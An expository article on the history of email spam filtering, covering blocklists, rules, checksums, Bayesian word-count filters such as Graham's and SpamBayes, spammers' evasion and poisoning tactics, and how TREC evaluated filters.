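# Spam filter evasion and the beginnings of adversarial classification in the 2000s

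## Email spam and the decision a filter makes

Spam is unwanted bulk email sent with little regard for who receives it. A spam filter is a program that separates spam from legitimate email, or ham. In about 2002, many filters began to learn the difference by counting words in messages that users had already sorted, and spammers began to rewrite their messages to get past them. Researchers who studied this contest during the 2000s produced some of the first work on adversarial classification, in which an opponent changes the data in response to the classifier.

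Some definitions of spam include the efforts to block it. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2006), a long review of the field, defined spam as unwanted communication meant for an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". According to Cormack, people disagree about whether perhaps 3 percent of messages are spam, which matters for any filter that learns from examples labeled by people.

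### Who sent spam, and why it paid

While the US government controlled much of the internet's backbone, its rules forbade most advertising there. In 1978, a computer maker received an official rebuke for sending a product notice to 600 network users, as Hayes recounted in *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam* (2003). The rules changed in 1993, and by 1997 spam was what Cormack calls a cottage industry.

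For *The facts of spam*, a newspaper column, Garfinkel (1998) telephoned some of the people who were sending him spam. A marketing company in Spokane had sent 150,000 messages in seven weeks and found 31 people willing to distribute its products, which it considered a good result. A three-person firm in California sold bulk-mail software for $129 and offered its customers more than 35 million addresses to download. Most senders used throwaway accounts because most internet providers forbade spam. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), the essay that popularized filters based on word counts, describes senders ranging from businesses with so-called opt-in lists, which did not hide their names, to people who hijacked mail servers to advertise pornography.

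Spam was growing fast. Cranor and LaMacchia (1998), in *Spam!*, studied mail arriving at AT&T and Lucent. Garfinkel reported that they found spam rising from 5 percent of incoming internet mail in April 1997 to 15 percent that September. Of 400 messages that users had complained about, 35 percent advertised ways to make money, 11 percent adult entertainment, and 10 percent spamming services or software. Brightmail, a company that sold filtering, put spam at 8 percent of all email in 2001 and over 40 percent by the end of 2002. Hayes pointed out that such companies had an interest in large numbers, and he counted 26 percent in his own mail.

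Graham put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalog mailing. The business worked because sending cost so little, under $30 for millions of messages according to Garfinkel. Even if a single million cost $30, fifteen responses would cost the spammer $2 each. If a paper catalog costs 50 cents to print and post, a million of them cost $500,000, and each of the 3,000 responses costs about $167. *Tightening the net*, a review of filtering tools by Carpinter and Hunt, gives an example of a spammer's income. A mailing to 200 million addresses with a response rate of 0.001 percent sells 2,000 units of a $50 product, and a 25 percent commission comes to $25,000. These are rough estimates (researchers measured spammers' sales and profits only later), but the two response rates for spam are of the same order of magnitude.

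The burden of spam fell mostly on its recipients. Graham estimated that if a million people each spend one second deleting a message, they lose about five man-weeks in total.

Cheap sending limits what filters can achieve by blocking alone. If filters stop nine messages in ten, a spammer can restore the old number of responses by sending ten times as many, for a few hundred dollars. Graham hoped filters would also force spammers to dilute their sales pitches, lowering the response rate further, so that fewer businesses would find spam worth sending. This did not happen quickly. A few years later, Carpinter and Hunt cited many reports that spam made up substantially more than half of all email.

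### From the sending server to the mailbox

Email lets strangers write to each other without prior arrangement. In *Internet Mail Architecture*, a description of how the email system fits together, Crocker (2009) treats this openness as a core benefit and spam as a by-product of it.

The author's mail program passes a message to a submission server. A sending server then looks up the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) in the Domain Name System, or DNS, the internet's directory of names, to find which machine accepts mail for that domain. The two machines exchange commands and replies in an order set by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The sending machine first transmits an envelope, which holds a return address for error reports and the recipients' addresses, and then the content, which consists of a header section and a body (Klensin, 2008, *SMTP*). The message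 may pass through several relays before a delivery agent puts it in the mailbox, where the recipient's mail program finds it.

The header section is a list of named fields. The sender's side supplies From, To and Subject, and each server along the route adds a Received line with trace information. The body holds the text, or a tree of parts that can include formatted text, pictures and attached files. Very little of this is reliable evidence about the sender. The return address on the envelope need not match the From field. The core design does not require anyone to prove who they are, so a spammer can forge From and invent earlier Received lines. The numerical network address (IP address) of the machine that connects to the receiving server is harder to fake because it comes from a layer beneath the mail system, and operators often treat it as authoritative.

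An operator can filter at almost any point along this path. A server can refuse a connection based on its IP address, before receiving the message, or refuse the message after scanning its content. The delivery agent or the recipient's mail program can sort the mail that the server accepts, and some organizations route all their mail through an outside company first. Carpinter and Hunt note that a filter on the server is easier to administer but applies one set of rules to everybody, while a filter in the user's mail program can learn from that user's corrections.

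It also matters whether a filter acts before or after the server accepts a message. Under Klensin's standard, a server that has replied that it accepts a message must either deliver it or report the failure. If the server refuses the message during the connection, the sender learns that it did not get through and has to deal with the problem. After acceptance, a failure report goes to the return address, and if a spammer has forged that address, a bystander receives the report, often with the spam attached. Many filters therefore move suspected spam silently to a quarantine folder, but quarantined mail can
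 overwhelm a server. During the outbreak of the Sobig virus in 2003, the infected messages that Cormack's filter correctly quarantined came to more than 5 gigabytes a day, filled the disk, and stopped legitimate mail from arriving.

### Blocklists, rules and checksums

Before 2002 most operators relied on a mix of three methods. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2008) dates the oldest widely shared blocklist to 1997, when the network engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began listing IP addresses that had sent them spam. They first distributed the list to network routers, which dropped all traffic from those addresses. In *History Question*, a message to a mailing list, Vixie (2008) credited his colleague Eric Ziegast with the version that others copied. In October 1997 Ziegast put the list into the DNS, so that a mail server could look up each connecting address and refuse its email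 without blocking other traffic.

Such a lookup takes almost no computation and doesn't require examining the message. It also blocks mail from every innocent user of a listed server, which some of the list's defenders saw as useful pressure on the provider. Spammers responded by moving to other servers. Carpinter and Hunt observed that several people usually had to complain before an address was listed, and that a spammer could send millions of messages in the meantime.

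Hand-written rules look at the message itself. Graham found that the word "click" occurred in 79.7 percent of his spam and only 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. One line of code could block every message containing the word, but a person who receives 40 legitimate messages a day would lose about one every two days. Graham spent about six months adding more rules, but the last few percent of spam became very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. Spammers can also evade a rule by changing how they write a word. In Hayes's example, a filter rejects subject lines containing "inkjet". The spammer writes "i-n-k-j-e-t" instead, while the filter blocks a friend who wants advice about a printer.

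Checksum filters work because spammers send the same message to many people. A program computes a short number from the full text of a known spam message, and servers compare the number for each new message with those in a shared database. The known spam came from honeypots, which are mail accounts set up only to attract spam, or from users' reports. Vipul's Razor, a cooperative system started by the programmer Vipul Ved Prakash, relied on such reports. Legitimate mail almost never matches by accident. But adding a few random characters to each copy changes the number completely, and by 2003 Brightmail reported that 90 percent of spam messages were unique. Filter makers turned to looser matching that ignored the variable parts. Some spammers then filled most of the message with random characters and put the advertisement in a picture.

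### Weights, thresholds and two kinds of error

A single rule is a weak basis for a decision, so later rule-based filters, such as the open-source program SpamAssassin, added up scores from many rules. Much of the research on filters that learn is based on the same kind of addition.

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each message to a class, here spam or ham. It works from features, which are properties a program can check, such as whether the message contains a certain token (a word or other short string). A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature points to spam and negative if it points to ham. It adds the weights of the features present and compares the sum with a threshold:

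score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the verdict is "spam" if the score exceeds t.

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, wᵢ is its weight, and t is the threshold. Suppose that "click" has a weight of 1.5, "free" 1.0, "mortgage" 2.0 and "meeting" −2.5, with a threshold of 3. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Message | Tokens present | Score | Verdict | Result |
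|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam offering cheap loans | click, free, mortgage | 4.5 | Spam | Correct |
| Note from a colleague with a link | click, meeting | −1.0 | Ham | Correct |
| Letter from the recipient's own bank | click, free, mortgage | 4.5 | Spam | False positive |
| Spam with one vague sentence and a link | none | 0 | Ham | False negative |

A false positive is ham that the filter treats as spam, and a false negative is spam that it treats as ham. Raising the threshold to 5 would let the bank's letter through, but also the loan offer. Both messages have the same score, so no threshold can separate them, and the filter needs another feature, such as the bank's usual sending address.

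The two errors are not equally harmful. A false negative wastes about a second of the recipient's time, unless the message carries a virus or a fraud that succeeds. A false positive can lose the recipient a job offer. Cormack adds that the damage varies from one message to the next. A traveler will notice that a ticket receipt is missing and look for it, but nobody looks for an unexpected message from a spouse asking them to come home at once. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was ten times as bad as receiving spam. He also pointed out that a better filter makes each false positive more dangerous, because people stop checking the spam folder.

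Researchers use λ for how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to deliver a spam. If a filter estimates the probability of spam at p, blocking the message has an expected loss of λ(1 − p) and delivering it has an expected loss of p, so the filter should block only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.9 when λ is 9, and 0.999 when λ is 999. Studies commonly used these three values of λ, though Carpinter and Hunt found no evidence that losing a legitimate message is 9 or 999 times as bad as receiving a spam.

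### Evasion, poisoning and test messages

In evasion, a spammer changes a message so that it gets past a filter that stays the same. With the filter in the table, disguising "mortgage" so that people can still read it lowers the loan offer's score by 2.0, and adding the word "meeting" lowers it by another 2.5. The score falls from 4.5 to 0, and the message reaches the inbox.

Poisoning changes the filter. If the spammer sends many messages containing "meeting" and recipients mark them as spam, a filter that learns from those reports will raise the word's weight. At a weight of 2.0, the colleague's harmless note scores 3.5 and goes to quarantine. After enough such losses, the recipient may switch the filter off. Fixed rules are immune to poisoning, but some other older methods are not. Carpinter and Hunt describe spammers who posed as legitimate sites to get those sites blocklisted and so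 discredit the list.

Attacks also differ in what the spammer can learn about the filter. In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words help. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages, or queries, and sees which ones the filter blocks. Cormack points out that a spammer can learn something about a filter merely from the server not rejecting a message. If the filter is open source, a spammer can download it with its rules and test messages privately. Evasion and poisoning can each be passive or active, and the active forms are more dangerous to the filter's operator.

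### The years 1998 to 2012 in outline

- 1998: research groups published the first spam filters based on Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities with evidence.
- 2002 and 2003: Graham's essay brought statistical filters to a wide public, and spammers turned to disguised words and random text.
- 2004: researchers published a formal model of a classifier and an opponent who replies to it.
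- 2005: public tests began to compare filters on the same streams of mail, and researchers counted the queries an attacker needs.
- 2006 and 2007: spam in pictures spread, and standards for authenticating a sender's domain took shape.
- 2008: researchers showed how to poison a filter that learns from incoming mail.
- 2008 to 2012: researchers measured what spammers sold and earned, and traced the banks that handled their payments.

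## Building a filter from word counts

A statistical filter computes its weights from mail that people have already sorted, whereas the loan-offer example used invented ones. To build such a filter, a developer collects labeled spam and ham, splits each message into tokens, estimates how strongly each token points to spam, combines the estimates and sets a threshold. The mathematics leaves many of the details open, and filters published between 1998 and 2003 got very different results from the same basic idea.

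### Turning counts into weights

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, described each message by a list of yes-or-no features, mostly the presence or absence of particular words. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a message with the features x is spam:

P(spam | x) = P(x | spam) × P(spam) / P(x)

P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam. P(x | spam) is the chance that a spam message has exactly this combination of words, which nobody can estimate directly because almost every combination occurs only once. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by assuming that words occur independently within each class, so the chance of the combination is the product of the chances of the individual words. The assumption is false, since spam containing "mortgage" is more likely than other spam to contain "rates", but it leaves only two numbers to estimate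 for each word.

Dividing the formula for spam by the same formula for ham removes P(x), and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log [P(spam | x) / P(ham | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham)]

The left side is the log-odds of spam, and the right side is a linear classifier whose weight for each word depends only on how common the word is in each class. If 400 of 4,000 spams and 20 of 4,000 hams contain a word, it is 20 times as common in spam, and its presence adds ln 20, or about 3.0. A word's absence also shifts the sum, usually by much less.

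### The filters of 1998

Sahami and colleagues dropped words that appeared fewer than three times and kept the 500 features with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. The candidate features also included about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 non-text properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu and whether the message arrived at night. The filter blocked a message only if its probability of being spam exceeded 99.9 percent, the threshold for a λ of 999. The researchers doubted that naive Bayes gave accurate probabilities but found that this threshold worked reasonably well.

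They trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3 percent of the spam, and 97.1 percent of the messages it blocked were spam. Adding phrases made little difference. Adding the other properties raised these figures to 98.3 and 100 percent.

These messages came from folders whose owners had already deleted much of their ordinary mail, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They trained a filter on 2,593 messages from one person's previous year and classified all 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 spams and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate messages. One of the three was a spam forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine business. Sahami and colleagues judged the system ready for commercial use because the recipient would have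 lost nothing important. That judgment seems generous for a filter that let through one spam in five, and a single week of one person's mail gives little evidence of how often it would block important messages.

At the same conference, Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented another naive Bayes filter, SpamCop. It caught 92 percent of spam and blocked 1.16 percent of legitimate mail, according to *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003). Graham's one-line rule against the word "click" blocked about the same share of legitimate mail but caught less spam.

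### Graham's recipe

Graham had not heard of either paper when he described his filter in *A Plan for Spam* in August 2002.

1. Collect about 4,000 spams and 4,000 hams.
2. Split the full text, including headers and HTML (the formatting code), into tokens. Letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs belong to tokens, and everything else separates them. Ignore case, HTML comments and tokens made only of digits.
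3. Count how often each token occurs in each collection, and double the ham count. Skip the token if the two numbers now add up to less than 5.
4. Divide each count by the number of messages in its collection, treating any result above 1 as 1. Call the results b for spam and g for ham. The token's spam probability is p = b / (b + g), held between 0.01 and 0.99.
5. When a new message arrives, give tokens without a probability 0.4, and pick the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie farthest from 0.5.
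6. Combine them: P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)].
7. Treat the message as spam if P is above 0.9.

For a token that occurs 400 times in 4,000 spams and 20 times in 4,000 hams, b is 400/4,000 = 0.1 and g is 2 × 20/4,000 = 0.01. The token's probability is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. Without the doubling it would be about 0.95.

Graham chose the doubling, the two limits and the 0.4 by trial and error. He doubled the ham counts to avoid false positives. Doubling halves a token's odds of spam unless the token is at one of the limits, so twelve tokens between the limits can cut the odds for the whole message by a factor of 4,096.

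In most spam, all fifteen tokens had a probability of 0.99, which made a dull example, so Graham printed the numbers for an unusual spam email, a business proposition with a formal vocabulary. The last column of this table converts each probability into log-odds, ln [p / (1 − p)], so that the contributions can be added together.

| Token | Spam probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | +4.60 |
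| promotion | 0.99 | +4.60 |
| republic | 0.99 | +4.60 |
| enter | 0.908 | +2.28 |
| quality | 0.892 | +2.11 |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.79 |
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.54 |
| very | 0.148 | −1.75 |
| organization | 0.125 | −1.95 |
| people's | 0.090 | −2.31 |
| supported | 0.090 | −2.31 |
| sorry | 0.082 | −2.41 |
| standardization | 0.073 | −2.53 |
| mandatory | 0.047 | −3.00 |
| shortest | 0.047 | −3.00 |

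The sum is about 2.23, which gives odds of 9.3 to 1 and a probability of 0.9027. The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a sum of 2.20, so the filter barely caught this message. If the spammer had left out "valuable" and no other strong token had taken its place, the probability would have dropped to about 0.67.

In the table, "madam" scored high because it never occurred in Graham's legitimate mail, and "republic" because it appeared in Nigerian fraud letters. "Enter" was wrongly counted as evidence of spam, since it usually appeared in instructions for unsubscribing but had an innocent meaning here. No one writing rules by hand would have listed most of these words. Graham's counts also turned up "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

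### Why the results differed so much

| Filter | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sahami and colleagues, one user's week | 36 of 45 (80%) | 3 of 177 (1.7%) |
| Pantel and Lin | 92% | 1.16% |
| Graham, August 2002 | more than 99.5% | 0 of about 4,000 |
| Graham, January 2003 | about 99.75% (4 of 1,750 missed) | 5 of about 7,740 (0.06%) |

The two 1998 filters and Graham's used much the same mathematics, but Graham gave five reasons why his did better than Pantel and Lin's. Pantel and Lin had trained theirs on only 160 spams and 466 legitimate messages. They ignored the headers, which Graham thought was probably the most important difference. They reduced words to their stems, so "mailing" and "mailed" both became "mail". They combined all the tokens in a message instead of the fifteen most extreme, so the ordinary words in a long, chatty spam could outweigh the telltale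 ones. They also did not bias their filter against false positives.

Graham had not rebuilt the filter made by Sahami and colleagues, so his explanation is an informed guess. Their results give some support to his point about headers, because their biggest improvement came from properties such as the sender's domain. But later tests by the volunteers behind SpamBayes, an open-source filter that began as an implementation of Graham's essay, showed that message bodies alone or headers alone were enough for a very good filter. Using both worked best, according to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*. Graham's filter and the earlier one were also tested on different mail. Graham used his own, which was full of programming terms that spammers seldom used.

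Graham's false positive rate also depends on which messages count as legitimate. He left out four blocked messages, including two that reached him because of a typing error and a reply from a bulk-mail company he had contacted while pretending to be a customer. Counting all four would roughly double the rate from 0.06 to 0.12 percent, still about a tenth of Pantel and Lin's. Graham put little trust in the 0.06 percent figure and treated the five errors as bugs to fix.

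One of the five was a letter from Egypt typed entirely in capitals, which the 2002 version would have let through. The filter blocked it because of a change meant to improve the tokens. By January 2003 his filter kept upper and lower case apart, treated exclamation marks as part of a word, and marked tokens from the subject line, the address lines and links. The old filter gave every form of "free" a spam probability of 0.76, while the new one gave "free" 0.65 in the body of a message and 0.98 in the subject line, and "FREE" in the subject line 0.9999. The number of tokens it recognized grew from about 23,000 to 187,000. Because many of these were rare, the filter used a plainer form of a word when it had no data for the exact one. Hindle writes in *An Introduction to the Spambayes Project* that SpamBayes' developers also tested keeping case but dropped it because it made no significant difference.

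### Was it Bayesian?

Within a month of Graham's essay, Gary Robinson, an expert on recommendation systems, objected that its method was not really Bayesian. A post on the technology site Slashdot, *More on Bayesian Spam Filtering* (michaeld, 2002), brought his objection to a large audience.

The programmer Tim Peters (2002), who worked on SpamBayes, had already found a gap in the formula, which he explained on a mailing list for developers of the Python language. Graham starts from the probability of spam given each word. For two words X and Y, and with the naive assumption, Bayes' rule then requires

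P(spam | X, Y) = A / (A + B), where
A = P(spam | X) × P(spam | Y) / P(spam) and
B = P(ham | X) × P(ham | Y) / P(ham).

Graham's formula lacks the divisions by P(spam) and P(ham), which cancel out only if spam makes up exactly half of the mail. Peters at first suspected Graham had doubled the ham counts to make up for the omission. But Graham told him that his inbox held about equal amounts of spam and ham, as Peters reported in *Mozilla and summary of bayes calcs* (2002). Graham said he left out the share of spam because it changed from hour to hour and predicted nothing. When Peters added the missing terms, the results were neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

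So one can defend Graham's formula as a special case of Bayes' rule. What Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, added was a prior belief about each word, which matters most when data are scarce. If a word has occurred in a single message and that message was spam, the raw estimate is 100 percent, although almost any word can turn up in legitimate mail. Robinson replaced the raw estimate p(w) with

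f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the probability assumed for a new word, and s is the strength of that assumption. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. A word seen in one spam and no ham then gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and a word seen in ten spams and no ham gets about 0.95. Graham's recipe ignores a word found only in spam until its fifth occurrence, then gives it 0.99. Robinson reported that f(w) made classification more reliable in every test.

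### Letting the filter answer "unsure"

SpamBayes' developers had a more practical problem with Graham's formula. It gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including the ones it got wrong. This is partly because the formula treats words as independent. In Graham's data, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, and the formula combines them into 0.9997, as if a message containing one word were no more likely to contain the other.

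Robinson's first replacement had the opposite fault. It spread the scores out so much that ham and spam overlapped, and the best threshold was hard to find and differed from user to user. He then proposed a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher had devised for pooling the results of separate experiments. If n probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their logarithms follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. A total far out on that curve is evidence that the numbers are not a random mixture. The filter makes this check twice:

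- H is the share of the chi-square curve lying below −2 Σ ln f(w). It approaches 1 if the message contains many words typical of ham.
- S is the share lying below −2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)). It approaches 1 if the message contains many words typical of spam.
- The message's score is (1 + S − H) / 2.

Robinson's article defines H and S the other way round, but the score is the same. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes SpamBayes' default settings, under which a score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between means "unsure". An earlier version put the lower limit at 0.2.

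With Graham's fifteen probabilities, S is about 0.97 and H about 0.92, because the message strongly resembles both spam and ham. The score is about 0.52, in the middle of the unsure band, whereas Graham's formula gave 0.90. A message with no telling words also scores near 0.5, since S and H roughly cancel. Robinson's example of conflicting evidence was a spam that one friend forwards to another during a conversation about spam, which is the kind of message Sahami and colleagues' filter had wrongly blocked.

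The new method did not make fewer mistakes overall. Peters tested it on 20,000 hams and 14,000 spams and reported in *spamprob combining* (2002) that it produced 3 false positives and 11 false negatives, against 2 and 11 for the previous method. But the previous method needed a very finely tuned threshold to achieve that result. A year later, in *How low can you go?* (2003), Peters wrote that chi-square scoring had turned the "spectacular failures" of Bayesian combining into unsure results. Users generally agreed that the messages in the unsure folder were hard to classify. One common example was the first advertisement from a company they did business with. People still have to look through the unsure folder, however, so a filter that puts every message there saves them no time.

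SpamBayes' developers accepted a change only if a test showed an improvement, and many clever ideas failed. The filter worked best when trained on roughly equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, or ham, and the two had to come from the same source and period. When several people trained it on current spam and old ham, it quickly learned to treat any message dated 2001 as legitimate. The developers also found that HTML tags tended to occur together, so a few HTML spams were enough to bias the filter against all formatted mail. They got the best results by removing most of the tags.

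### From an essay to ordinary mail programs

In an interview with the magazine ;login: (2004), Graham said he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. Earlier filters had worked so badly that filtering seemed hopeless, but any programmer who doubted his version could try it.

Within weeks, programmers were working on SpamBayes and Bogofilter, which was written in C. Both projects later adopted Robinson's scoring. Mozilla says its mail program gained basic junk-mail classification early in the development of version 1.3. *Better Bayesian Filtering* was a talk at the first Spam Conference, held at MIT in January 2003. Graham and others intended the conference as a chance for people writing filters to compare notes. Some critics complained that it was almost entirely about filters. Graham believed that a few spammers attended.

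The filters spread first among individual users. Some ran inside a mail program, and others, such as POPFile, could run between the mail program and the server and label messages as they arrived. Server versions came later, as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* noted in October 2003. SpamAssassin added a learning component but kept its hand-written rules, so word statistics made up only part of a message's total score. In March 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd wrote in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* that most widely used anti-spam products included a classifier trained on the user's own mail. They listed SpamAssassin, McAfee SpamKiller, Mozilla Thunderbird, Apple Mail, POPFile and SpamBayes. SpamBayes eventually passed 700,000 downloads.

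The programmer Jeff Atwood reported in Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* that in 2004 POPFile classified 95 percent of his mail correctly within a day, 97 percent within a week and nearly 99 percent after two months.

### One filter for each person

Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter. A mail program would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary messages and one for spam, and each deletion would add a training example. New users could start with a shared filter until they had enough mail of their own.

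Personal training lets a filter use evidence specific to its owner's mail. Graham received many messages about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. Personal training also lets people disagree about what spam is. Graham cared most about its effect on spammers. If everyone runs a copy of the same filter, a spammer can install it and adjust a message until it passes. By 2003 a company was already offering to run customers' mailings through SpamAssassin and report whether it would stop them. A spammer facing filters that all differ has to send a test mailing after every change.

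A filter trained on one person's mail can also miss spam that happens to share that person's vocabulary. In 2002, a spam advertising web hosting reached Graham's inbox containing the words "perl", "python", "scripting" and "morris", the surname of a friend. For most people those words would have been neutral, and the filter would probably have caught the spam.

*Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an essay on jerf.org, disputed that personalization would help much. It argued that spammers could train their own filters on the millions of spam and ordinary messages available online, and that whatever passed those filters would usually pass other people's. The disagreement is about how much different people's ordinary mail has in common. Graham had good evidence that his mail was distinctive, but he was a programmer with unusual interests, so other people's mail may have been less so.

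### Graham's prediction

*A Plan for Spam* begins with the claim that spammers can get around any barrier except one that recognizes their message, because they have to deliver it. The argument depends on several premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

Filtering by word counts assumes that the filter processes the same text the recipient reads. A disguised word or a picture of text can deliver a sales pitch to a person while leaving the filter few useful words to count. Graham argued that the filter would learn the disguises. "C0ck" with a zero is stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary spelling, because legitimate mail never contains it. This holds only if spammers keep using the same disguise and the filter has seen it often enough.

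Graham's filter also depends on sales pitches differing from ordinary mail. He found that spammers used a limited vocabulary; none of his 4,000 spams contained the word "describe", for example. By January 2003, however, he had trouble filtering two kinds of spam that lacked the usual sales talk. One imitated a personal note from a woman inviting the reader to chat. The other offered contract programming from countries such as Bulgaria and used the same vocabulary as his real mail.

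Graham's last premise was that the surviving spam, which he expected to consist of a neutral sentence and a link, would draw too few clicks to pay for the mailing. He put the lowest price of sending a million messages at about $200. With fifteen responses per million, that is about $13 per response, and a filter that blocks 95 percent of the messages raises it to about $267. At the $30 per million assumed earlier, the same filter raises the cost per response from $2 to only $40, which a seller of expensive goods could afford. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the price of sending, which Graham knew only roughly.

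*Spam Filtering's Last Stand* predicted almost the same message, a polite note about a proposal with a link in it, but drew the opposite conclusion. Spammers would learn to write such notes, people would no longer be able to recognize spam at a glance, and the filters would stop working less than a year after their wide adoption. Graham proposed that if neutral messages did sell, the filter could follow the link and classify the page behind it, but *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* argued that spammers would then disguise the page.

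The essay set too short a deadline for a general collapse of filters. In late 2003, Graham told ;login: that the two best filters caught about 99.9 percent of spam, and Atwood's results came the following year. These are enthusiasts' reports about their own mail, but they are hard to reconcile with such a collapse. Graham's forecast that spammers would give up had not come true either. Four spams had got past his filter in the month before the MIT conference, and only one was the neutral note with a link that both essays had predicted.

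## Measuring how well a filter works

Graham and Atwood each tested a filter on their own mail, so their results are hard to compare. A better result could have come from a better filter or from a mailbox that was easier to sort. To find out which, researchers had to run many filters on the same messages, which required collections of real mail.

### Where the test messages came from

Spam is easy to publish, but releasing ham exposes the people who wrote the private letters in it. Most people who built public collections therefore took ham from one source and spam from another.

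| Collection | Ham | Spam | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists | 481 | Ham on one subject, and almost no headers |
| SpamAssassin corpus | Mailing lists and the developers' own mail | 31% of the total | Ham mostly from people interested in spam filters |
| Enron-Spam | Mail of six employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company | Various outside sources | Ham and spam from different places |
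| TREC 2005 | 39,399 messages to Enron employees | 52,790 | Spam from 2005 disguised as mail from 2001 and 2002 |
| TREC 2007 | 25,220 | 50,199 | A single server over three months |

A filter that learns will use any difference between the spam and legitimate mail it is trained on, including differences that have nothing to do with spam. On Ling-Spam, it can get a low error rate by recognizing messages about linguistics. SpamBayes' developers had run into the same problem when their filter learned to treat any message dated 2001 as legitimate.

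Ling-Spam can also make a good filter look bad. Its makers removed the formatting and every header except the subject line. Cormack reports in his review that when he and his colleague Thomas Lynam ran ordinary filters on these stripped messages, SpamAssassin missed 95.4 percent of the spam and Bogofilter missed 59.5 percent. Bogofilter did about as well as other filters once the messages were in a format it could read.

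In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam describe how they combined email from two sources and tried to remove signs of which source each message came from. They started with 43,000 messages that the US energy regulator had published while investigating Enron, and added about 50,000 spams from 2005. They rewrote the spams' headers so that the messages seemed to have reached Enron's server between the summers of 2001 and 2002, and replaced the recipients' names with those of Enron employees. To find clues they had missed, they trained two filters on the mixture and searched the filters' word lists. They found and removed a handful, such as times that ignored daylight saving and version numbers of server software that did not fit the period.

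### Checking the labels

Testing a filter requires knowing whether each message is really spam, and users' own reports are not accurate enough for this. One of Cormack and Lynam's collections held the 49,086 messages that a user they call Mr. X received between August 2003 and March 2004. X used SpamAssassin and reported the mistakes he noticed. Labels based on his reports marked 421 spam messages as legitimate. A filter that caught all of these would have appeared to block 4.5 percent of X's legitimate mail, more than ten times the true rate for the best filters.

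To correct the labels, Cormack and Lynam ran several filters and rechecked each message where a filter's result differed from the label. They repeated this with other filters until no labels changed. The method takes much less reading than checking every message, but it cannot find a wrong label that matches every filter's result.

Even careful people label spam inconsistently. William Yerazunis, who wrote the filter CRM114, sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and labeled three of them differently the second time. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website where volunteers voted on whether messages in the TREC 2005 collection were spam. They cast 357,380 votes, disagreeing with each other about 10 percent of the time and with the official labels about 6.75 percent of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the errors in the labels, because the volunteers had not received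 the mail themselves and could not know, for example, whether an Enron employee had signed up for a sports betting pool. Cormack and Lynam had at first marked the betting pool messages as spam too, and changed the labels after looking at who else received them.

### Replaying mail in order

Many early studies used tenfold cross-validation. The researcher divides the messages at random into ten parts, trains the filter on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. This uses every message for both training and testing, but it lets a filter learn from spam that arrived after the message it has to classify. Cormack and Andrej Bratko tried cross-validation and chronological tests on the same messages and got substantially different results.

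The Spam Track ran from 2005 to 2007 as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of comparative tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A program gave each filter the messages in order, one at a time. The filter returned a verdict and a score, and the program then gave it the correct label, as if a user had immediately corrected every mistake. The filters could not use the network, so the tests left out blocklists. In the first year, the organizers tested 53 filters from 17 organizations on 318,482 messages (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*).

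Three of the four main collections that year were private. Participants submitted their filters, and the owners of the mail ran them and reported the results, so the filters could be tested on real ham without anyone publishing it.

### Rates, averages and areas

TREC reported false positives as a share of all ham (the ham misclassification rate) and false negatives as a share of all spam (the spam misclassification rate). It did not report accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly. Accuracy can be misleading because a filter that blocks everything is 95 percent accurate if 95 percent of incoming mail is spam.

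The false positive rate also depends on the denominator. In a test of 41 commercial filters for the magazine *Network World*, Snyder divided the number of blocked legitimate messages by the number of all messages, rather than by the number of legitimate ones. The test had 2,386 legitimate messages and 8,027 spams, so every reported rate was less than a quarter of the true rate.

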